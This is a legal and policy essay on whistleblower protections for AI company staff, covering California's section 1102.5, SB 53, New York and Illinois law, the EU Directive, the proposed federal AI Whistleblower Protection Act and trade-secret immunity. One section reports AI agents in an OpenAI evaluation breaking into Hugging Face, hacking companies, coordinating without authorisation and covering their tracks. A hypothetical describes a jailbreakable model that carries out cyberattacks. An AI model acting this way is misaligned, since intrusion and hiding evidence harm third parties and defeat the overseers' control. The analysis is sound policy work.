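# Whistleblower law and AI risk: the lawbreaking requirement, trade secrets and proposed fixes

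## Why do whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and what does that leave out at AI companies?

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer from punishing that person for a protected disclosure, meaning a report the law covers. Such punishment is called retaliation and includes dismissal, blacklisting and loss of equity. Most American whistleblower statutes protect employees only if they reasonably believe that the disclosure shows a violation of law. This lawbreaking requirement became an issue in AI policy in 2024, when staff at companies building frontier models, the most capable AI systems, objected that many of the dangers they worried about involved no violation of law.

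The objection is serious because outsiders know so little. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. Insiders' reports are valuable even where regulators already see a great deal. By the paper's figures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

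### Dismissal at will and the reasons for the lawbreaking requirement

Employment in the United States is generally "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time and for almost any reason. A company may therefore fire an engineer for giving a safety warning unless a specific rule forbids it. No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Where an anti-retaliation rule does apply, the employee can sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or get their job back.

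California's courts created one such rule, and a case about aircraft parts shows its limits. Richard Green inspected fuselage and wing components for Ralee Engineering. He alleged that the company kept shipping parts that had failed inspection, and that it dismissed him for complaining about this to managers and the company president over two years. Ralee answered that even if this were true, no statute prohibited its conduct. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co*, Justice Chin (1998) let the claim proceed because federal aviation regulations, which carried out a safety policy that Congress had enacted, required quality-control inspections. Without those regulations, Green would probably have lost, however bad the parts were.

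Chin insisted on enacted law because "public policy" has no precise definition, and judges who recognised it freely would be doing the legislature's work. He also thought employers need notice of the conduct that could make them liable for damages. LawAI adds that letting a company fire someone for reporting its crime would discourage future reports, and that the public's interest in enforcement justifies some interference with freedom of contract. This reasoning applies poorly to a danger that no legislature has addressed, because a court has no text to check the report against and the employer can fairly argue that it had no notice.

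To meet the lawbreaking requirement, an employee needs only "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity, Chin wrote, not proof of a violation. The court let Green's claim proceed even though it was unclear whether the regulations applied to a subcontractor like Ralee. But Chin also repeated an earlier holding that the dismissal claim is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". This limit matters at AI companies because for years they managed their models' most dangerous capabilities mainly through their own safety policies.

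### Section 1102.5 and the rest of the patchwork

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, so the most important statute for their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The statute has developed largely as a tool for enforcing the law. Justice Liu (2023) recounts in *P. ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that the legislature passed it in 1984 to protect employees who report crimes or violations at work, and that it first covered only reports to government. Amendments in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, extended it to employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Since 2013 it has also covered reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

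The law has only ever protected reports of lawbreaking. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. Within that limit the protection is broad, and some of its details suit AI companies well. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety testers, whose job is to find problems. It also applies when the employer only suspects that someone may make a report. In the case before Liu, a nightclub owner had fired a bartender who complained to him about her unpaid wages, and the court held that a disclosure counts even if the recipient already knows of the violation. A researcher who confronts executives with a violation they already know about is therefore protected. The California Labor Code (2024) also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent such disclosures. It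 does not list journalists or the general public as recipients.

Several federal laws offer narrower protection than this state law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of publicly traded AI companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can help when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in deploying or marketing its technology or in seeking investment, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The Supreme Court held in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects complaints about workplace safety.

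Congress has also passed whistleblower statutes for particular industries, including rail and food. The railroad act protects reports of "hazardous safety or security conditions" as well as reports of lawbreaking. Congress has passed nothing comparable for workers at AI developers. An employee not covered by any statute can still bring the kind of claim Green brought, but the rules for such claims vary by state, and LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help it is hard to predict whether a court will accept one.

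### The complaint from inside the companies

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the ..." that concerned them "are not yet regulated". They made four demands of the companies, not of legislators: no agreements that bar criticism over risk, an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other processes have failed. The last demand goes well beyond section 1102.5, though the signatories accepted that once a proper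 internal and regulatory process existed, concerns should go through it before being made public.

In the law review note *Filling the A.I. Gap*, Alivia Kiefer (2025) uses the term "A.I. Gap" to describe the lack of protection for employees, especially at privately held firms, who want to expose practices that are unsafe but not explicitly illegal. She finds that Dodd-Frank, the False Claims Act (which concerns fraud against the government) and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive don't protect these employees, and she proposes redefining whistleblowing to include concerns about risk.

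Kiefer's gap includes both unsafe practices and "speculative or ethical" risks, which should be considered separately. Few reformers want to protect every speculative fear. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill of May 2025, would cover substantial and specific dangers. Bullock and Arnold support the bill and expect it to leave out reports of highly speculative future harms. Some people inside the companies do give warnings of that general kind. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher went public in September 2026 with concerns about AI escaping human control, and that members of Congress responded by calling for new rules. A specific, documented danger is the harder case for existing law.

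### One dangerous release under each law

Bullock and Arnold offer such a case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases. A routine internal evaluation shows that, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting designed to get round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports the results in confidence to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires them.

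Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse. They write that after a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that covers the company's conduct, but that it is at the very least highly uncertain whether the conduct is illegal. They compare the situation to that of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled that case, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and courts found them legal until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005.

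Their cyberattack example, however, contains two wrongs, the dangerous release and the lie about the tests, and the law treats them very differently. LawAI describes a similar case without a lie, in which a company finds that its model can give effective help with making bioweapons and deploys it anyway. Here is the result for the cyberattack case with and without the false statements.

| Law | The company misstates its test results | The company is candid about them |
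|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Probably protects the report, as a report of deception or fraud | Protects it only if the employee can reasonably point to some other violation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protects it at a listed company, if the falsehood may mislead shareholders | No protection |
| Dodd-Frank | Protects it if the falsehood may break securities law and the employee goes to the SEC | No protection |
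| Workplace-safety law | No protection, since the danger is to the public | No protection |
| Railroad and food-safety acts | No protection, since they cover other industries | No protection |
| Common-law claim | Possible, if the lie offends a policy found in a statute | Doubtful without a statute or regulation on the danger itself |

Bullock and Arnold are somewhat too pessimistic about their own example. Federal law already prohibits deceiving consumers and defrauding investors, and California's section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal statute. This applies at private companies too, because lying to private investors is also fraud. Since January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also prohibited materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it defines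 that term to cover only harms far larger than tens of millions of dollars.

Stock market listings strengthen this reply, chiefly for staff outside California. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent company has traded publicly for two decades. Employees of all these companies can now invoke Sarbanes-Oxley. OpenAI's employees can do so only if OpenAI lists its shares or otherwise has to file reports with the SEC.

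None of this protects an employee whose company is open about the dangers of its models. Investors who have been told plainly that the models could do serious harm have little to sue over, but the warning doesn't make the release any safer. A reasonable belief protects the employee only if it is a belief that some law forbids the release. If she concludes, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that the release is lawful but extremely dangerous, she isn't protected.

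New legal duties can narrow the remaining gap without any change to whistleblower law, because each makes some dangerous conduct illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a safety promise, which would once have been an internal matter, can now violate the statute. Illinois has passed a law that METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes as largely similar. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't apply until 2028.

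### The European Directive

The Whistleblower Directive, which the European Union adopted in 2019, also protects reports of violations of law, and to that extent Kiefer is right that it shares the American flaw. It is much more generous in other respects. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive and the EU's AI Act, explain that it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and requires employers to show that any adverse action was unrelated to the report. Whistleblowers may choose freely between internal channels and public authorities. They may go to the press if nobody acts on a report, normally within three months, or at once if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. The Directive also covers attempts to evade the spirit of a law, as well as breaches of its letter.

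The range of laws the Directive covers has changed since Kiefer wrote. From 2 August 2026 it explicitly covers violations of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the Act. That article also requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A European employee in the cyberattack case could therefore report the weak safeguards as a possible violation, even if nobody lied. In this example, the flaw Kiefer finds in both systems is now much smaller in Europe, because the EU has regulated more of the danger.

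Some doubts remain about how well this works in practice. Writing before August 2026, Koivula and Koch noted that member states had yet to add the AI Act to their national whistleblower laws, and expected some to be late. They also thought it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself without releasing it. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for sending anonymous reports directly to its AI Office, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Koivula and Koch nonetheless expected reporting to national authorities to give the strongest protection.

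### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that over that summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks.

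Suppose an OpenAI employee in California had told a government agency in June that the test environment would not contain the agents. No general American law set a standard for containing AI agents in a company's own tests. Section 1102.5 would have protected the warning only if the employee could reasonably tie it to a legal duty, most plausibly SB 53's requirement that the company follow its framework. Otherwise, the employee would have had to rely on SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic danger. A colleague in Europe would have had little more protection, since the Directive did not yet explicitly cover the AI Act and the risk arose inside the company.

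By August the Californian employee could have reported the same facts with far more confidence. Unauthorised access to computers is a federal crime. The offence requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent does the intruding. This matters less to a whistleblower than to a prosecutor, because a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, and the wording of section 1102.5 does not require the employer to be the one who broke it.

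California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If a court agrees, the weak safeguards were unlawful before the attack, and the employee's June warning was a report of lawbreaking. The employee would still have had to show that it was reasonable to believe the safeguards were unlawful five months before the state sued. On these facts, the law protects employees least when a warning could still have prevented the attack.

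Even after the break-in, an employee could also have lost protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. Section 1102.5 covers reports to government bodies and certain people within the company. It would not have protected an employee who took evidence of the intrusion only to an outside research group, even if the intrusion was clearly a crime. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

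## What could replace lawbreaking as the test for protection?

An employee who warns of a danger before anything has gone wrong often cannot name a law the company is breaking. Reformers have proposed three remedies. Legislators can turn safety practices into legal duties, so that neglecting them breaks the law. They can protect employees who report that a company has broken its own policy. Or they can adopt a danger standard, which protects reports of a serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. SB 53 combines new duties with a narrow danger standard, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add a broader one at the federal level.

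### Legal duties under SB 53

SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework and follow it. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines them as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. A company that ignores its framework breaks the law, so section 1102.5 protects any of its employees in California who report it.

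The Act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this ban as covering large developers, but the enacted text covers all frontier developers, regardless of revenue. Only the ban on false statements about compliance with a framework is limited to large developers.

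These duties address both of Justice Chin's reasons for insisting on enacted law. A court can check the report against a written text, and the employer has little basis for claiming it lacked notice, because it wrote the framework.

The weakness is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company must describe its approach in a framework, but a poor approach meets the requirement as long as the company follows it. The company may also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could lower a threshold, release a model that the old version would have stopped, and publish its justification weeks later. An employee who reported the release in the meantime would have to argue that the old version still applied. Some frameworks have also included exceptions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that Anthropic's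 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. A release made under such an exception would not breach the framework.

Legislators also tend to write duties after an accident shows the need for them. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds of incident on its list involve harm that has already happened, usually death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in triggered no disclosure rule, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An employee who complained that OpenAI had failed to notify the state would have been protected only if they had reasonably but mistakenly believed that the law required it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor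 them for conduct that could get past another company's security. If that duty had existed in June, a warning about weak containment would have been much more likely to count as a report of lawbreaking.

### Breaches of company policy

In early 2025 a working group on frontier AI, whose advice California's legislature later drew on for SB 53, published a draft report that seemed to favour protecting employees who report risky conduct only when that conduct breaches company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to this limit, speaking for themselves and not for the Institute for Law & AI. They called it highly unusual and warned that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each commitment in a strict policy would expose the company to more protected reports, while having no policy would leave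 employees with nothing to report. They pointed out that existing laws protecting reports of lawful dangers consider how serious and how likely the danger is.

The objection is sound against a test that relies on policy alone, and it applies with less force to SB 53. SB 53 makes the framework binding, so if a company breaks a precise promise, an employee can report it and the state's attorney general can sue. A large developer can't simply go without a framework, because the Act requires one that addresses ten listed topics, but it can address them vaguely. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, almost nothing counts as a breach, whereas if it promises to run a named test before each release and to stop at a stated score, anyone with access to the results can tell whether it did so.

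Publication, however, discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and regulators can compare a company's framework with a competitor's. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 would help show whether this outweighs the incentive to be vague. Meanwhile, employees are least protected at the company that has promised least, which may well be the one where a warning matters most.

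### The wording of the danger standard

Most danger standards are modelled on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. It protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress extended similar protection to employees of federal contractors in a 2013 pilot programme and made it permanent in 2016, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. Staff at an AI company that sells to the government may therefore already be covered by a danger standard, at least for dangers connected with the contract.

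New York applies almost the same wording to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects reports of a practice that the employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger. The version in force until recently, which the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King keeps online as *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered only violations that themselves created such a danger. Section 740 now also covers individual contractors, whom section 1102.5 leaves out.

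Since January 2025, the Illinois section *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* has protected employees who have a "good faith belief" in a substantial and specific danger "to employees, public health, or safety". The state previously required "reasonable cause". The National Law Review noted that Illinois courts had not yet defined the new phrase, but said it might make claims easier to bring. If courts take it to mean only an honest belief, an employee could still be protected after badly misjudging the science.

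Both states have also passed AI laws that will make large developers publish safety frameworks, New York's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 and Illinois's act from 2028. The states' general whistleblower statutes already protect someone who reports a breach of these acts to the state, so neither act needs its own clause for that. The general statutes also protect reports of dangers that the new acts don't address. An engineer in a company's Manhattan office therefore has broader protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

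### How courts judge "substantial and specific"

The leading case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), concerned traffic safety. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk, and her agency dismissed her the next year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected her whistleblower claim as a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. The Federal Circuit ruled that the board had used the wrong test, one meant for reports of gross mismanagement. It said a reported danger should be judged by how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how bad it would be. The first two factors bear on whether the danger is specific, and the third on whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative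 or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

When the case came back, the Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that the law protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm was serious, it had already happened, and she had named its cause. The court added that her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. Reviewing earlier cases, it found that successful employees had shown either past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. The Merit Systems Protection Board cancelled her dismissal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), more than six years after it took effect.

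Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that AI risks would pass this test, because their nature and timing are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. The disagreement is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the 2008 ruling rejected the argument that a report of danger loses protection when reasonable people could debate the policy behind it. An employee's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew could reach the same conclusion. A safety researcher with test results can often meet that standard, even if other researchers would interpret the results differently.

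Low probability is a bigger problem. Suppose a company is about to release two models. The first will almost certainly lead to 40 deaths within months. The second has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths and will otherwise cause none. Expected deaths are about 40 for the first and 100 for the second. A report on the first would easily pass the *Chambers* test, but a company lawyer would call the second danger improbable and quote the court's words in support.

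The employee's best reply is an example the court took from the Act's legislative history. A Senate committee wrote in 1978 that general criticism of the Environmental Protection Agency for doing too little would not qualify, but that a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, American regulators require reactor designs with an expected frequency below one large meltdown in 10,000 years. A reactor ten times worse than that would still have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of a large meltdown in a given year, and an engineer who reported its cooling system would presumably be protected. On this reading, the flaw must be specific and present, but the disaster can be unlikely. A case cited in the 2010 ruling fits this reading. The board protected a body-armour designer who complained that real mines were far more powerful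 than those he had been told to design for, even though the harm depended on soldiers encountering such mines.

A researcher who can show that a particular safeguard fails against particular prompts is in the same position as the engineer. A researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast, or that future models may develop hidden goals, is closer to the critic of the environmental agency and would probably lose.

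The words "public health or safety" also limit protection. A break-in at a software platform may cost money and expose data without physically endangering anyone, so an employee who predicted the Hugging Face attack might not have been protected even in New York. Her case would have been stronger if she had also reported that the same agents could reach a hospital or a power company.

### A belief that disclosure lowers the risk

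Hastings-Woodhouse reports a proposal that would avoid the problem of low probabilities by protecting an employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure will reduce the chance of a catastrophic incident. She discusses it for a government-run project to build human-level AI, but a legislature could apply the same wording to private companies. The employee would have to show that telling the recipient would reduce the danger, but not how large the danger was. A report on the model with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people would clearly qualify.

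The proposal might also protect many other disclosures. An employee who thinks that all frontier development is reckless could argue that any embarrassing disclosure slows it down and therefore lowers the risk. Courts would have to rely on the word "reasonably" to exclude such claims, without a body of cases like the one on "substantial and specific". The proposal also needs a definition of "catastrophic". If a legislature used California's definition, an employee who foresaw 40 near-certain deaths would have no protection.

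### SB 53's catastrophic risk

SB 53 protects some employees who report a lawful danger, but its danger standard has several more conditions than New York's. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition now in force. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

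- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some early commentary describes a draft of the bill with a higher threshold. In July 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) was analysing a version that required more than 100 deaths. The enacted threshold is lower and also counts serious injuries, which readers could easily miss in the Institute for Law & AI's complaint that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. Forty deaths and eleven serious injuries would meet the threshold, but 50 deaths with no other serious injuries would not.

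The institute is right that the threshold is inconsistent with other laws. In a case about hospital security, the Merit Systems Protection Board found possible bodily injury to staff serious enough to be "substantial". California's number also produces an odd result for the two models, because the Act excludes the near-certain harm but arguably covers the unlikely one. The near-certain 40 deaths fall outside the Act unless at least eleven more people would be seriously hurt. The 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is large enough, but the employee must still show that the risk is "material" and the danger "specific". She has a fair argument, since the legislature wrote the Act for catastrophes, which are usually unlikely, and told courts to construe it liberally.

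The single-incident rule excludes harms that accumulate, such as the institute's example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. The institute also reads the list as leaving out any cyberattack that a human directs, whatever the scale. That may be too pessimistic. A user who types in a target and lets an agent do the rest arguably exercises no "meaningful" oversight, so a court could treat the attack as the model's own conduct. An employee who relied on that reading would still be risking her job.

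Only "covered employees" have this protection, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The institute points out that everyone who works on information security might count, because critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that cause loss of property. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or part of it. An engineer on a product team who happens to discover a dangerous capability probably has no protection for reporting it as a danger, although she could still report a breach of the framework. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, fall outside the Act unless a court treats them as employees.

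### "Failure to appropriately respond"

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove most of these limits. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. It has no casualty threshold or list of pathways, and it protects reports of dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety. It also protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and the whistleblower need not show a wider danger. The bill counts only breaches of federal law as violations, so a breach of SB 53 would not qualify as one.

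For dangers, however, the bill protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete "any failure to appropriately respond to". They argue that these words double the employee's burden, since she must prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. No comparable federal statute requires her to prove both, the bill does not define an appropriate response, and an employer could cite any token measure as proof that it had responded.

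The bill protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that the conduct she reports is a violation. She does not have to prove that there was a danger or that the company failed to respond to it appropriately, but she must reasonably believe both. The second belief can be hard to form. A junior researcher may know exactly what a test showed but nothing about what the executives did next. If she tells her supervisor an hour after the test, the company has had no time to respond, so the bill, read literally, might not protect the first and most useful warning.

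Gitau and colleagues' case against the phrase is stronger than the case for it. Developing frontier models creates some danger even at a careful company, and the phrase directs attention to companies that neglect that danger. But protecting someone who reports a danger the company is already handling well does the company very little harm. The amendment Gitau and colleagues propose would also leave wording that courts have interpreted for decades.

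Congress had not passed the bill by 20 August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand the current proposals. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another proposal could shrink existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, apparently the bill circulating as the Great American AI Act. If such a law displaced SB 53's duties, Californian employees would have fewer violations to report, even if section 1102.5 remained in force.

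### Vague standards and narrow ones

Here is how each test would treat a report about the two models, assuming the first model would kill 40 people and seriously injure no one else.

| Test | Near-certain 40 deaths | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's legal duties | Protects the report only if the company breaks its framework | Protects it if the company breaks its framework or misstates the risk |
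| Company policy | Protects it only if a policy forbids the release | Protects it only if a policy forbids the release |
| New York's danger standard | Protects it | Probably protects it if the employee can name a specific flaw |
| SB 53's danger standard | No protection | Arguably protects a covered employee, if the harm follows a listed pathway |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protects it if the response seems inadequate | Probably protects it if the response seems inadequate and the flaw is specific |
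| Belief that disclosure lowers the risk | Depends on the definition of "catastrophic" | Protects it |

New York's standard does well here because it is broad. A danger standard makes it unlawful to punish the person who reported the danger, but it does not make the release unlawful or require the company to change its model. Companies may not know in advance what a broad standard covers, which is the usual complaint about such standards and similar to Chin's concern about fair notice. A company that is unsure whether a report qualifies can still avoid liability by not retaliating, which is a far lighter demand than guessing which releases a court might later condemn.

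Uncertainty hurts the employee more, because she must decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. SB 53's numerical thresholds do little to reduce it, since she still has to estimate whether a new kind of accident would hurt 45 people or 55, and whether it would count as one incident. The Institute for Law & AI expects this to deter people from reporting. Under New York's test, she would have to judge whether the danger is serious and whether she can say what causes it, which she could do with much more confidence.

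California could fix most of this problem and still keep its list of dangers. The statute could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger from a frontier model, and give the weapons, autonomous-crime and loss-of-control cases as examples. Companies and staff could still use the list to see what the legislature had in mind, but other dangers would be covered too. The legislature would also have to drop the casualty threshold and extend protection beyond covered employees. Otherwise an engineer outside the safety team who foresaw 40 deaths would still need to point to a broken law to be protected.

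## Can an employee reveal trade secrets or hazardous information to give a warning?

Whistleblower laws limit what an employer may do to a whistleblower's job and pay. Trade secret law is separate, so a company may still be able to sue an employee it is not allowed to fire. The conflict is serious at AI companies because the best evidence of a danger is often information the company keeps secret, and some of that information could do harm if it spread.

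### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Taylor and Stein, 2019), a guide for employers, quotes the federal definition, which includes methods, processes, programs and code in any form. Model weights easily fit this definition, since a rival who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it, and so do unpublished training methods. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) explains that secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms because the Supreme Court has weakened software patents and copyright covers only the exact expression of code. Katyal adds that companies often claim secrecy for information that may not qualify, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the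 information.

Test results are harder to classify. A detailed report is probably a trade secret, because a competitor could learn from it which safeguards work and which training choices to avoid. But a competitor would learn very little from the bare fact that a model failed a bioweapons test. The company may lose customers if that fact is published, but information meets the definition only if other people could profit from the information itself.

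Sprankling takes a broader view in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*. He suggests that the mere existence of an AI-designed biological weapon might be a trade secret, because the system's operator could invest in drug companies that would gain business if someone used the weapon. This argument strains the idea of economic value, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't be sure a court would reject it.

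A company that sues successfully can win damages and an order against further disclosure. In extraordinary cases, a court can have the material seized before the employee knows about the suit. Prison is a more remote risk, because the federal theft statute allows sentences of up to ten years only for someone who intends the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. Sprankling writes that without a special exception a whistleblower would face criminal as well as civil liability. That seems too strong for an employee who sends test results to a regulator and gives nobody a commercial advantage. Posting model weights online would be far riskier, and if the employee knew that a foreign government would benefit, the maximum sentence for economic espionage is 15 years.

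### The federal immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over trade secrets under federal law. It also gave whistleblowers immunity under both federal and state trade secret law. Katyal traces this immunity partly to the work of Peter Menell, a law professor who had argued for a public-policy exception to trade secret protection. Menell reasoned that the authorities can examine a secret without destroying its value to the owner.

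To qualify, the employee must make the disclosure "in confidence", which rules out a public post. The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local official, not a journalist or outside safety researcher. The information may reach the official indirectly, for instance through the employee's lawyer. The employee must also act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to the statute's text on GovInfo.

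This is a slightly milder form of the lawbreaking requirement. The violation need only be "suspected", and there is no stated requirement that the suspicion be reasonable. The text also covers "investigating", so an employee who suspects that a release is illegal may show the evidence to a lawyer and ask whether it is. An employee who is sure that the release is lawful but dangerous has no immunity.

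Suppose a member of a California company's safety team tells the state's attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids the company to fire her for it. But if her report contains trade secrets, the federal immunity doesn't stop the company from suing her. She could argue that the suit is itself retaliation, but she would be testing that argument under a statute that has been in force for less than a year. The same problem arises under New York's broader danger standard, and would arise under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act unless Congress adds an immunity. The bill would prevent a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a protected disclosure, but the company could still bring a trade secret claim under a statute.

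A separate rule covers sealed court filings, and it does not require lawbreaking. Suppose a New York company fires an engineer for reporting a danger that broke no law. She is immune if she describes the trade secret in a sealed complaint. Oddly, she was not immune when she gave the same facts to the state in confidence, while it might still have prevented the harm.

Sprankling wrote that, without comprehensive AI regulation, it was unclear whether a whistleblower could reasonably believe that a company had broken the law. That gap has since narrowed, because SB 53 created new duties that Californian staff could suspect a company of breaching.

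### Two employees who took documents

Courts have disagreed about how much the immunity protects employees in practice. In 2016 Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, carried boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after company lawyers had interviewed him about its claims practices. He refused to return them, and when Unum sued, he said he had given the documents to his lawyer to pursue the company for unlawful conduct. The federal court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the case. According to Taylor and Stein, it ordered him to deliver the documents to the court and destroy all copies, and found that Unum would probably win a claim for conversion (the wrongful taking of property).

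Menell objected in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the court had misread the statute and produced the chilling effect Congress wanted to prevent.

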